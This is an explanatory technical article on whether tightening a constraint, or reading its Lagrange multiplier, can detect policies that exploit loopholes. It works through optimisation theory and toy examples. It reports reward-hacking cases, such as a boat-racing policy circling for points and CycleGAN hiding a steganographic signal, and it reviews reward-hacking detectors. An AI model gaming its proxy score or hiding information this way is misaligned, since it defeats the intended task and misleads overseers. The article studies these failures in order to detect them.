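# Tightening a Constraint to Detect Exploitation: Sensitivity Tests and Shadow Prices

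## Limits, shadow prices and the question a tightening test asks

Many automated systems work under a limit. A delivery robot may have ten minutes for its route, and a language model may have a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) for each answer. A system's policy is the rule that picks its actions, and engineers usually judge a policy by the score it earns while staying within the limit. A tightening test makes the limit slightly stricter and measures how the score changes. The test is meant to detect policies that rely on a weak spot right at the limit, which should lose a lot of their score, while policies that solve the task should lose only a little.

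Suppose a policy scores well, but its score collapses when an evaluator cuts its limit by 5%. This shows that the score depended on the last 5% of the limit, but not why. The policy may have exploited a flaw in the limit, or it may have followed a legitimate plan timed to finish just before the deadline. A second possible warning sign is the limit's shadow price, a quantity from optimisation theory that many training methods already estimate. But a high shadow price can have the same innocent explanation.

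### Scores and loopholes

An evaluation records a proxy score, a number that stands in for the outcome its designers wanted. A high score can accompany a poor outcome. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Researchers wanted a boat that finishes the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The policy they trained steered the boat in circles through a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it scored on average 20% more than human players.

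Gaps of this kind are hard to rule out in advance. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that if all policies are allowed, including those that randomise their actions, this condition can hold only when the proxy or the true reward is constant and so cannot distinguish better policies from worse ones.

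A loophole is a way to satisfy the recorded constraint or score without doing what its designers meant it to require. Edge exploitation is a narrower category, in which a flaw in where a limit is set, or in how someone measures the limited quantity, allows a gain in proxy score without a matching gain in the true outcome. Suppose a contest has a ten-second time limit, but the timer starts only when a program prints its first line. A program that does all its work before printing anything exploits the edge of that limit. The CoastRunners boat used a loophole in the score, with no limit involved. The difference affects how to fix the problem. Dharna and colleagues note that a flawed score usually needs a new reward, while a flawed environment needs bug fixes or constraints that the designers had left implicit, though they concede that the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

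### Limits and their prices

A limit, or budget, is the maximum value allowed for a constrained quantity. Columbia University's teaching note *Graphical Analysis* defines slack as the difference between the permitted value and what a given solution uses. If the robot has ten minutes and its route takes eight, it has two minutes of slack.

A constraint binds when it changes the best achievable result. A solution can be at the limit without the constraint binding. The lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) give the example of minimizing (x − 3)² when x may not exceed 3. The best x is 3, which is on the boundary, but it would also be 3 without the limit.

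The Lagrange multiplier, written λ, is the weight on a constraint in the optimisation. The optimiser subtracts λ from the score for every unit of the constrained quantity and maximises the result, instead of forbidding an overrun. The shadow price is the gain in the best achievable objective per unit of loosening. In an example from Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022), raising a limit from 5 to 6 lifts the best result from 8 to 10, so the shadow price is 2. *Lecture 10* adds that the step should be tiny relative to the limit, because a shadow price is a rate of change.

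Under suitable conditions, the multiplier equals the shadow price. Lee's simplest case minimises (x − 2)² with x no greater than 1. The multiplier is 2, and loosening the limit by 0.01 lowers the minimum by almost exactly 0.02. The equality holds only locally, and a large change in the limit may alter which constraints bind. It can also fail when redundant constraints leave many multipliers that fit equally well.

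For policies that make a sequence of choices, the standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost under a limit. *CLAUSE* (2025), for example, describes an AI agent that answers questions by searching a network of facts, with separate budgets for search, delay and tokens. The ideal multiplier on the token budget is its shadow price, the gain in answer accuracy from one more token. During training, however, the multiplier is a running estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price that rises while cost is above the budget and can fall when the policy becomes safely conservative, and warns that training can oscillate. The multiplier in a training log may therefore be some way from the true shadow price.

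### Sixty hours of work

For example, a freelancer has 60 hours to sell. Jobs pay 8 per hour for the first 40 hours, 5 for the next 40 and 2 for the 40 after that. The freelancer earns the most by working all 40 hours at 8 and 20 hours at 5, for a total of 320 + 100 = 420.

One more hour would bring in 5, so the shadow price is 5. The multiplier is also 5. If the freelancer were charged 5 for every hour worked, hours that pay 8 would still be worth taking, hours that pay 2 would not, and hours that pay 5 would break even. Working exactly 60 hours would then be one of the best choices even without a limit.

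Now cut the limit by 3 hours, or 5%. The freelancer drops three hours at 5 and earns 405, a loss of 15, or 3.6%. Proportional sensitivity is the percentage loss of performance divided by the percentage tightening of the limit, here 3.57 / 5, or about 0.71. For a small change it follows directly from the shadow price:

$$\text{proportional sensitivity} \approx \frac{\lambda \times \text{limit}}{\text{best total}} = \frac{5 \times 60}{420} \approx 0.71$$

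The same ratio equals the pay for the last hour (5) divided by the average pay per hour (7). It stays below 1 because the freelancer fills the best-paid hours first, and the best achievable reward in a CMDP also has diminishing returns. The ratio has no units, so it can be used to compare a time limit with a token limit. A raw shadow price can't be used this way because it depends on the unit, and measuring the work in minutes instead of hours lowers it from 5 to 0.083.

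The direction of the change can also matter. At a limit of exactly 40 hours, adding an hour gains 5, but removing one loses 8. Beyond 120 hours there is no more paid work, so the limit has slack and the shadow price is zero.

### Three ways to tighten

The figure of 405 assumes that the freelancer replans for 57 hours. A tester can also change the limit and keep the old policy, which gives what the later discussion calls the frozen-policy curve. The result then depends on details of the plan that made no difference at 60 hours. If the best-paid jobs come first, stopping at hour 57 still yields 405. If the 20 hours at 5 come first, the lost hours are worth 8 each, the total is 396, and the proportional sensitivity is 1.14. If the client pays only on delivery at the end of hour 60, the total is zero and the sensitivity is 20. All three schedules are legitimate and earn 420 under the original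 limit.

Real optimisation problems behave like this too. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Linear Optimization* describes a drug company that buys a raw material and extracts an active ingredient from it. The most profitable plan uses every gram of the ingredient. If the material contains 2% less of it than expected, which amounts to tightening the limit by 2%, output falls by 2% and profit by 21%. Profit falls this sharply without any exploitation because the company has already spent its budget of 100,000 dollars against revenue of about 109,000, so a small loss of output removes a large share of a thin margin.

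Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) found worse results in a larger survey of 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard library of linear programming test cases. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) report that in 13 of these problems, errors of 0.01% in the less certain data made the computed optimum violate some constraint by more than 50%. In a problem named PILOT4, random errors of up to 0.1% violated one constraint half the time, and the average violation was 125% of the required value. A solver places its answer exactly on the boundary because the optimum lies there, which leaves no margin for data that later turn out to be slightly wrong.

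Changing the limit and then retraining or re-solving gives the re-optimised curve, the only one of the two that the shadow price describes. Lee states that the sensitivity formula predicts the best achievable performance after re-optimisation, not the performance of the old solution. The gap between the curves can be very large. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that, for every NETLIB problem, a new solution protected against all data errors of up to 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1%. In the drug example, the protected plan switches to a steadier raw material, and its profit is about 6% below the original. If performance collapses on the frozen curve but falls only slightly on the re-optimised one, the old plan was brittle and the task remained feasible, but the test doesn't show whether the brittleness came from a trick.

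But retraining only approximates re-solving. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tests PPOSaute, an existing method for training under cost limits, with the limit cut from 25 to 5. In a simulated walking task called Ant, the average return went from 2,711 to 2,704, well within the reported spread of either figure. Part of the reason is that the looser limit was slack, with the policy's average cost at only 17.5. In two other tasks the return clearly rose under the stricter limit, which cannot happen to a true optimum because any policy that meets a limit of 5 also meets a limit of 25. In 16 navigation tasks the retrained policies never got their cost down to 5, so their returns are not points on the re-optimised curve for that limit.

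The remaining option is to keep the limit fixed and change how the constrained quantity is measured. Suppose the freelancer's time sheet rounds every work session down to whole hours. Sessions of 80 minutes then count as one hour each, so 60 recorded hours cover 80 real ones and total earnings rise to 520. If the limit is cut to 57 recorded hours, the freelancer can still work 76 real hours and earn 500. The loss is 3.8% and the proportional sensitivity is 0.77, barely above the honest freelancer's 0.71. The shadow price of a recorded hour is 6.67 instead of 5, though a larger loophole can push it below 5. If the limit is instead kept at 60 and the time sheet records every minute, an honest freelancer still earns 420. The one using 80-minute sessions drops from 520 to 420 even after replanning, a 19% loss that distinguishes the two far more clearly than tightening the limit did.

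Designers of training environments face the same choice of measure. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have simulated robot hands play the piano under safety limits and offer three ways to record a breach. For a rule that joints must stay within a set range, the measure can be whether any joint was out of range at a given moment, what fraction of the joints were, or how far out they were. Under the any-breach measure, once one joint is out of range, others can follow without increasing the recorded violation. The fraction measure rises with each additional joint, so a policy that had relied on this freedom would show a higher violation with no change in its behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that a constraint's guarantee covers only the quantity it controls. For instance, a cap on edits to a prompt limits changes to the text,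 but the effect on a model's behaviour must be tested separately.

### Full use and exploitation

A freelancer who works all 60 hours of a 60-hour limit has done nothing wrong. Optimal policies normally run right up to a binding limit. Lee sets out the relevant condition, complementary slackness, under which a constraint with a positive multiplier must have no slack at the optimum. Working close to the limit and having a positive shadow price are therefore ordinary signs of good optimisation. Exploitation differs in the true outcome. The honest freelancer's 420 comes from 60 real hours, as intended, while the extra 100 on the flawed time sheet comes from hours the rule was meant to exclude.

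A small disturbance does sometimes expose a trick. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a model that turned aerial photographs into street maps and then rebuilt the photographs from the maps. The model was trained to make the rebuilt photograph closely match the original, and it did so by hiding a faint, fine-grained signal in the map. Noise of about 1% of the brightness range, invisible to the eye, ruined the reconstruction. This fragility alone could not prove there was a trick, because PILOT4 broke under smaller disturbances without one. Chu and colleagues also amplified the contrast of the maps until the hidden signal appeared, and they found that smoother noise did little damage, which showed that the information was in the fine detail and not in the visible map.

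The usual way to detect exploitation is to compare the proxy with the true outcome. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built a set of six detectors. Two make that comparison, and the other four look for signs such as abnormal reward patterns or unusual sequences of actions. On 2,156 training episodes labelled by experts, the full set caught 81.7% of the real cases, and 78.4% of the episodes it flagged were real cases. Comparing the proxy with the true outcome requires a measure of the true outcome, which is often hard to obtain or missing. A tightening test can run on the proxy score alone, which makes the test easy to run but a collapse in the score hard to interpret.

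Several kinds of evidence bear on whether tightening a constraint can distinguish exploiting policies from honest ones. Theory describes the curve of an optimal policy, but few trained policies are optimal. Training experiments that vary a cost limit provide measured curves and multipliers, but where no loophole is known, they can show only what sensitivity looks like without exploitation. Researchers who plant a loophole know which policies use it, though the setting is artificial. Audits of code for graphics processors examine flaws that nobody planted, but the limit there is an error tolerance, which may behave differently from a budget of time or money. Regulated firms respond to real thresholds with real money at stake, though an outside observer has to infer much of what they did. No known study takes policies already sorted into honest and exploiting and checks whether the multiplier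 separates them, so any verdict on the shadow price as a detector has to be inferred from this related work.

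## The curve an optimal policy traces as its limit tightens

When a limit becomes stricter, the best achievable score usually falls. Under fairly mild conditions, a 5% cut in the limit lowers that score by at most 5%. Testers can compare a measured loss with this theoretical bound, but it applies only to policies that are optimal for each limit, and ordinary tasks can violate its conditions.

### Why returns diminish

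A CMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for which state follows each action. Every action in every state earns a reward r and incurs a cost c. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its expected reward and cost are

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

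The perturbation function V(b) is the best expected reward of any policy whose expected cost stays within the limit b:

$$V(b)=\max_{\pi}\,\{R(\pi) : C(\pi)\le b\}.$$

A graph of V against b is the re-optimised curve. It never falls as b grows. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the curve is also concave, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never rises above it. For any weight μ between 0 and 1,

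$$V(\mu b_1+(1-\mu)b_2)\;\ge\;\mu V(b_1)+(1-\mu)V(b_2).$$

Each extra unit of budget therefore adds no more than the unit before it. (Their constraints are minimum requirements, and a change of sign turns these into maximum costs.)

This is less obvious than it looks. Averaging the internal settings of two neural networks does not generally give a policy with the average of their rewards. The proof avoids the problem by describing a policy through its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state:

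$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Expected reward is the sum of ρ(s,a) × r(s,a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ.

Now let π₁ be the best policy at limit b₁ and π₂ the best at b₂, with occupation measures ρ₁ and ρ₂. Paternain and colleagues rely on an older theorem that the set of occupation measures is convex, which means some policy has the occupation measure μρ₁ + (1 − μ)ρ₂. Expected cost and reward are linear in the occupation measure, so this policy's expected cost is the same weighted average of the two policies' costs, which is at most μb₁ + (1 − μ)b₂, and its expected reward is μV(b₁) + (1 − μ)V(b₂). The best policy at the intermediate limit must earn at least that much reward, which is the inequality above.

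The simplest way to mix two policies is to toss a weighted coin before each run and follow π₁ or π₂ throughout. A single policy can reproduce the result by choosing action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a) divided by the total ρ for that state. This policy differs from an average of the two policies' action probabilities. If π₁ spends nine times as long in some state as π₂, an equal mix follows π₁'s choice there 90% of the time.

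When there are finitely many states and actions, the curve consists of straight segments. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an optimal policy under K constraints needs to mix at most K + 1 deterministic policies, meaning policies that never randomise, so a single limit needs at most two. *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications* (2008) proves a matching result for problems where a decision-maker spends a fixed budget on learning. Deterministic policies reach the corners of the profit curve, and the slope between corners equals the shadow price. The freelancer's earnings had this shape, with slopes of 8, 5 and 2.

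*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses concavity to bound the best value when the mix of starting states changes, rather than the limit.

### Two bounds on the loss

Suppose the limit falls from b to b − δ. The multiplier λ gives a lower bound on the loss. Paternain and colleagues proved that if rewards are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), the problem has no duality gap. This means that with the right λ, charging for cost gives the same best value as enforcing the limit:

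$$V(b)=\max_\pi\,\big[R(\pi)-\lambda\,(C(\pi)-b)\big].$$

Any policy that meets the stricter limit has a cost at least δ below b, so for that policy the expression in square brackets is at least R(π) + λδ. It cannot exceed V(b), the maximum over all policies. So R(π) is at most V(b) − λδ, and since this holds for every policy that meets the stricter limit,

$$V(b)-V(b-\delta)\;\ge\;\lambda\delta.$$

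For the freelancer at 60 hours, λ is 5, and a cut of 3 hours costs exactly 15. A larger cut can cost more than λδ. Cutting from 60 hours to 30 costs 180, while λδ is only 150, because the later cuts remove hours that pay 8.

If a tester cuts several budgets at once, the best achievable performance falls by at least the sum of each budget's multiplier times its cut. *CLAUSE* writes the best expected accuracy of its question-answering agent as a function of three budgets, so this bound would apply to that accuracy if a tester cut all three.

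The upper bound comes from mixing. Take any stricter limit b₀, no higher than b − δ, that some policy can meet. Follow the best policy for b₀ on a fraction δ/(b − b₀) of runs and the old policy on the rest. The average cost is then at most b − δ, and the average reward falls by that fraction of the difference between V(b) and V(b₀). The optimal policy can only do better, so

$$V(b)-V(b-\delta)\;\le\;\delta\,\frac{V(b)-V(b_0)}{b-b_0}.$$

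For the freelancer, b₀ = 0 gives an upper bound of 3 × 420/60 = 21. Choosing b₀ = 40 gives 3 × 100/20 = 15, which matches the lower bound. A tester who knows the best result at one stricter limit can therefore work out the largest possible loss before running the test.

If some policy has zero cost and a non-negative reward, V(0) is at least zero, and the upper bound simplifies to

$$\frac{V(b)-V(b-\delta)}{V(b)}\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{b}.$$

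A 5% tightening then reduces the value by at most 5%. "Disproportionate" can therefore be defined exactly as a proportional sensitivity above 1. The mixture that achieves the bound runs the old policy 95% of the time and does nothing the other 5%.

These derivations hold whether or not the reward measures what its designers wanted. An optimal policy that earns its score through a loophole satisfies the same bounds as one that does the intended task, provided the definitions of the recorded reward and cost stay the same as the limit moves. So a 12% loss after a 5% cut in the limit and re-optimisation would show that some condition of the theorem had failed, but would not by itself be evidence of exploitation.

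The percentage form also depends on where the score's zero is set. Suppose the freelancer has fixed expenses of 380, which turn earnings of 420 into a profit of 40. The same loss of 15 is now 37.5% of the profit, and the proportional sensitivity rises from 0.71 to 7.5. The condition fails because doing no work now yields −380. The drug company's thin margin had a similar effect.

### Where the upper bound weakens or fails

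Suppose a delivery robot may use ten minutes a day on average. Driving its route takes nine minutes, and unloading 100 parcels takes one. If the limit falls to 9.5 minutes, the robot can make the full trip on 19 days out of 20 and stay at the depot on the other. It then delivers 95 parcels a day on average, a loss of 5%. But if it has to drive the route every day, only half a minute remains for unloading and deliveries fall to 50, so a 5% cut in the limit halves the score of an honest, fully re-optimised policy.

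The general upper bound still holds here. The strictest feasible limit is nine minutes, at which the robot delivers nothing, so the bound is 0.5 × 100/1 = 50. But the 5% figure no longer applies, because no policy has zero cost. The upper bound on the loss grows as the limit approaches the minimum the task requires.

*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Singh, 2021) gives a cruder bound that shows the same effect. The loss is at most the tightening multiplied by the range of rewards per step, divided by how far some known policy's average cost falls below the new limit. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the limit on average cost drops from 0.20 to 0.19. If a known policy has an average cost of 0.09, the loss is at most 0.10. If the lowest average cost of any policy is 0.185, the bound is 2, which is useless because it is twice the reward range.

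When no solution lies strictly within the constraints, the set of valid multipliers can be unbounded. *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* (2022) found such cases in NETLIB, the library whose optimal solutions were fragile under small data errors. Reformulating one of them, BRANDY, to restore strict feasibility made the model more robust to random errors of about one part in a billion, so some of the fragility came from how the problem was written.

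**Restricted policies.** Mixing requires a policy that can randomise. If the robot must follow the same plan every day, it can't stay at the depot one day in twenty, and the loss is again 50%. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, note that deterministic policies can be suboptimal when states and actions are finite. They also prove that deterministic policies can achieve every combination of reward and cost that randomised ones can in continuous tasks where no single state ever has positive probability, either at the start or after an action. The curve is then concave again, because natural variation in the environment takes the place of randomisation by the policy. For example, a robot could stay at the depot on the coldest 5% of mornings.

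The effect of banning randomisation varies by task. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) compared randomised and deterministic policies for agents that observe only part of their situation. Banning randomisation made very little difference in most problems with a fixed number of steps, but it substantially reduced performance in some that run indefinitely.

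Neural networks restrict policies in a different way, because they only approximate the ideal one. Let ε be the largest total error in a network's action probabilities in any state. With a single constraint, Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall in the value found through the multiplier by

$$(B_0+\lambda_\varepsilon B)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where B₀ and B cap the size of the reward and cost per step, and λ_ε is the multiplier under a slightly stricter limit. The shortfall shrinks with ε but does not shrink with the tightening. If trained policies can fall 3% short of the optimum, a 5% cut could produce an apparent loss of 8%. In a small navigation task, the duality gap grew as Paternain and colleagues merged grid cells into coarser blocks, and with very coarse blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy. They also concede that common networks output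 only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot split its probability between turning left and turning right without also allowing for driving straight ahead.

**Hard limits.** The theorem covers limits on expected cost, which individual runs may exceed, but many real limits apply to every run. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) studied budgets that a policy must not exceed at any point in a run, and proved that the best value can jump when the budget changes. Their example has one state and two actions. One action has no cost and no reward, while the other uses the entire budget and gives a reward of x. Even the slightest cut in the budget reduces the best value from x to zero. They also show that randomising does not help, because for any randomised policy there is a deterministic one with at least as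 much reward and no higher worst-case cost.

Another of their examples shows why a tester should know which kind of limit applied during training. The first step costs the whole budget half the time, whatever the policy does, and a costly action at the second step costs the whole budget again. Under a limit on expected cost, a policy can take the costly action half the time, regardless of what the first step cost. Its expected cost then equals the budget, but a quarter of its runs cost twice the budget. A tester who enforced the limit on each run would fail those runs even without lowering the budget.

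Limits on the largest cost at any single moment cause a related problem. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that optimization under such a limit can have a duality gap, even with only two states and under Slater's condition. The gap arises because the maximum cost over a run, unlike the total, is not linear in the occupation measure. A gap of size g also weakens the lower bound, since the argument above then guarantees a loss of only λδ − g, which may not be positive when the tightening is small.

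**Whole-number choices.** If the robot's 100 parcels came on one pallet that takes a minute to unload, a hard limit of 9.5 minutes would leave it with nothing. McMahan and Zhu show that hard budgets include the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Suppose one item weighs 6 kg and is worth 60, and another weighs 4 kg and is worth 40. A 10 kg limit allows both, for a total value of 100. At 9.5 kg the best choice is the heavier item alone, which lowers the value by 40% to 60.

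Even where V is concave, a training method may not find the policies that lie on it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Under an optimal policy, the agent chooses between its two available moves with equal probability wherever it is. Both optimal multipliers equal 1, so time is worth the same in all three places and every policy maximises the penalised reward. Knowing the multipliers therefore does not help to find a policy that meets the requirements.

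Calvo-Fullana and colleagues adjusted the policy and the multipliers together over 400,000 training runs. The policy kept switching between extremes. It met the requirements on average over time, but the individual policies along the way were not optimal. A tester who retrained at a stricter limit and kept the final policy could therefore record a large drop, or a gain, that depended only on when training stopped. This may be one reason measured curves are not always concave. Rozada and colleagues reduce the switching by adding small penalties on large actions and large multipliers. Under their assumptions, the policy itself then converges, though to the solution of a slightly altered problem.

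The monitoring task also shows that the percentage bound does not hold for minimum requirements. Raising both minimums from one third to 0.35, a 5% tightening, cuts the share of the agent's time left for the base from 0.333 to 0.30, so an honest, optimal policy loses 10%. The bound fails because doing nothing, which meets any maximum cost, does not meet a minimum requirement.

The bounds apply only to movement along one curve. If a tester changes how the cost is measured, c changes and V becomes a different function, and concavity doesn't limit how far the new V can be from the old one. The freelancer with the rounded time sheet lost 19% this way.

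### What changes when the policy is frozen

A frozen policy cannot replan or mix in another policy, so the upper bound does not apply to it. Suppose a score counts the pieces of work that stay within some limit. When the limit falls, a frozen policy loses exactly the pieces recorded as within the old limit but above the new one. The loss can range from none of its work to all of it.

In one example, inspectors check every job that lasts more than one hour, and the score is the share of jobs that go unchecked. An exploiting policy cuts all its work into jobs of 0.99 hours, so the inspectors check none of them. If the threshold drops by 5%, to 0.95 hours, they check every job and the score falls from 100% to zero, a proportional sensitivity of 20.

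An honest policy does not split its jobs, and their durations are spread evenly from 0 to 1.2 hours. At the original threshold of 1 hour, 83.3% of them pass unchecked. Tightening the threshold by 5%, to 0.95 hours, lowers that share to 79.2%. The score also falls by 5%, so the sensitivity is 1. The job-splitter looks very suspicious by comparison.

But suppose an honest courier carries 9.9 kg on every trip, under a limit of 10 kg per trip. If the limit falls to 9.5 kg and the loads stay the same, every trip breaks the rule and the courier delivers nothing. When the limit is plotted as a percentage of its original value, the courier's frozen curve is identical to the job-splitter's, with the full score at 99% or above and zero below. No calculation on these curves could distinguish the two, however finely a tester varied the limit.

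If a frozen policy's score collapses when the limit is tightened, that shows only that the score depends on where the limit lies. How suspicious this is depends on how often honest policies in the same task work this close to their limit. The test can also miss an exploiter completely. For example, a policy that split its work into half-hour jobs would avoid every check at either threshold, so its score would not drop.

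Retraining changes the comparison again, because the job-splitter can switch to jobs of 0.94 hours and avoid every check as before. The extra splitting may waste a little time. If each job includes three minutes of setup, the productive share of its time falls from 94.9% to 94.7%. The honest policy can't adapt this way, because it can't choose how long its tasks take.

| Policy | Original limit | Limit 5% stricter, frozen | Limit 5% stricter, re-optimised |
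|---|---|---|---|
| Job-splitter | 100% unchecked | 0% | 100%, using 0.94-hour jobs |
| Honest policy with jobs of 0 to 1.2 hours | 83.3% unchecked | 79.2% | 79.2%, if it still leaves jobs whole |
| Courier with many small parcels | 9.9 kg per trip | 0 kg | about 9.5 kg |
| Courier with one 9.9 kg parcel | 9.9 kg per trip | 0 kg | 0 kg |

After retraining, the honest policy loses 5% of its score and the exploiter loses none, so a tester who looked for the larger loss would mistake the honest policy for the exploiter. The exploiter recovers because its trick works at any threshold. If a loophole existed only just below one hour, it would disappear at 0.95 hours, and retraining could not restore the lost score. That collapse would not prove exploitation either, since the courier with a single 9.9 kg parcel also loses everything after replanning.

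## What a multiplier can and cannot reveal about a loophole

A tester who wants the re-optimised curve normally has to retrain a policy at every limit. Under suitable conditions, the Lagrange multiplier λ equals the slope of that curve at the current limit, and many training methods already estimate it. However, a steep slope is an unreliable warning of exploitation, because a loophole often makes the slope shallower. A policy with an easy way around a limit gains little when the limit loosens, so its multiplier can be lower than that of a policy that complies as intended.

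### The multiplier as a slope

Without a duality gap, tightening a limit b by δ costs at least λδ. The same argument shows that loosening it by δ gains at most λδ, so λ lies between the gain per unit from loosening and the loss per unit from tightening:

$$\frac{V(b+\delta)-V(b)}{\delta}\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;\frac{V(b)-V(b-\delta)}{\delta}.$$

If the curve is smooth at b, both ratios approach its slope as δ shrinks, so λ = V′(b). Economists call this the envelope theorem. *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource* (Caputo, 2007) traces it to Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1947 that the multiplier on a firm's required output equals its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit.

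The optimal policy usually changes when the limit moves, but the formula doesn't need to account for this. Lee derives the formula from two facts. At an optimum, any small adjustment changes the objective by λ times the change in the constrained quantity. If the constraint still binds after the limit moves by one small unit, the constrained quantity must also move by one unit. The objective therefore changes by λ, however the policy adjusts.

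The notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* prove a textbook version of the envelope formula under strong conditions. The objective and constraints must be smooth, and each limit must have exactly one optimal solution and one multiplier, both of which vary smoothly with the limit. In *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, Milgrom and Segal (2002) proved that the general formula holds under much weaker conditions. The best value must have a well-defined slope at the limit in question, but the set of choices can be anything, including one that contains loopholes.

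### A firm with a loophole

Suppose a rule requires a firm to cut its emissions by 10 units. The firm makes the cheapest cuts first, and the marginal cost of a real cut equals the number of units already cut, so r real cuts cost r²/2 in total. Ten real cuts cost 50, and slightly more would cost 10 per unit, so λ is 10. (Because this is a minimum requirement, tightening means raising it, and λ is the extra cost per unit.)

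Now the firm finds that it can buy paper credits at 3 each, which count as cuts but remove no emissions. It minimises its total cost, where c is the number of credits:

$$\min_{r,\,c\,\ge\,0}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}r^2+3c\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad r+c\ge 10.$$

Real cuts are worth making only while they cost less than 3, so the firm makes 3 and buys 7 credits. Its total cost falls from 50 to 4.5 + 21 = 25.5. The official record still has 10 cuts, but real cuts have fallen by 70%.

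The multiplier has fallen from 10 to 3 because the firm would meet any further requirement by buying credits at a price of 3. The curve is also flatter, since λ now stays at 3 for any requirement of 3 units or more, whereas without credits it keeps rising with the requirement and reaches 20 when the firm must cut 20 units.

The exploiting firm also does better in a tightening test. If the requirement increases by 5%, to 10.5 units, the honest firm's cost rises by 10.3% and the exploiting firm's by 5.9%. A tester who looked for a high multiplier or a large loss would flag the honest firm.

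Looking instead for a suspiciously low multiplier can raise a false alarm, because a cheap way of making real cuts can produce the same multiplier as a loophole. Suppose the firm has no credits but has a new filter that removes real emissions at a constant cost of 3 per unit. The minimisation problem is identical, except that c now counts real cuts. The cost and the multiplier are therefore the same at every requirement, so no calculation from these two numbers can distinguish the filter from the credits. Only the emissions differ, falling by 10 units with the filter and by 3 with the credits.

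The multiplier does not measure how heavily the firm uses the loophole either. The firm buys one credit if the rule requires 4 units and 97 credits if it requires 100. In both cases λ is 3, because λ equals the price of a credit whenever the firm is buying credits and could still buy more. Economists have used this equality to estimate a rule's shadow price for carmakers and banks from the cost of a known loophole.

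The result changes if the loophole has a cap:

| Case | Real cuts | Credits | Total cost | λ | Cost increase if the requirement rises 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loophole | 10 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 10.3% |
| Unlimited credits | 3 | 7 | 25.5 | 3 | 5.9% |
| At most 5 credits | 5 | 5 | 27.5 | 5 | 9.5% |
| Loophole closed, firm replans | 10 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 10.3% |

With a cap of 5 credits, the firm uses them all and makes 5 real cuts. It would have to meet any further requirement with real cuts, so λ is 5 even though a credit still costs 3. The cap has its own multiplier, 2, because a slightly higher cap would let the firm replace real cuts at 5 with credits at 3. This multiplier would be good evidence of exploitation, but calculating it requires already knowing about the loophole.

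A cap of 7 credits has no visible effect at the original requirement. The firm buys 7 credits, its cost is 25.5 and λ is 3, as with unlimited credits. But if the requirement doubles to 20, the firm needs 13 real cuts. Its cost rises by 80, while extrapolating from λ = 3 would give a rise of only 30. λ is the slope of the cost at the original requirement, so it doesn't show that the credits are about to run out.

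Closing the loophole raises λ back to 10. Since the requirement has not changed, this increase measures how much the firm relied on the credits. But λ would rise by the same amount if the regulator banned the legitimate filter instead.

Credits of this type cannot raise λ in this model, because they replace real cuts and the marginal cost is lower when the firm makes fewer of those cuts. Flaws in measurement can move the shadow price either way. On the flawed time sheet, which rounded 80-minute sessions down to one hour, the shadow price of a recorded hour rose from the honest level of 5 to 6.67. With 90-minute sessions, only ten minutes longer, 60 recorded hours cover 90 real ones. The last of those real hours pay only 2 each, so the shadow price of a recorded hour is 1.5 × 2 = 3, below the honest level.

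### When the slope is hard to read

Even an exactly calculated multiplier can be misleading, partly because its size depends on the constraint's units. The question-answering agent in *CLAUSE* has separate multipliers for edits, steps and tokens, measured in accuracy per edit, per step and per token. Suppose the multipliers are 0.01 for steps and 0.0002 for tokens, with budgets of 5 steps and 1,000 tokens. The step multiplier is 50 times as large, but a 5% cut in the token budget lowers accuracy by about 0.01, while the same percentage cut in the step budget lowers it by only 0.0025.

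A multiplier can also be very large just because the limit is small. For example, if we maximise x subject to x² ≤ b, the best x is √b and the multiplier λ is 1/(2√b). This makes λ equal to 5 when b is 0.01 and 50 when b is 0.0001, but in both cases cutting b by 5% lowers the best x by about 2.5%.

#### Kinks

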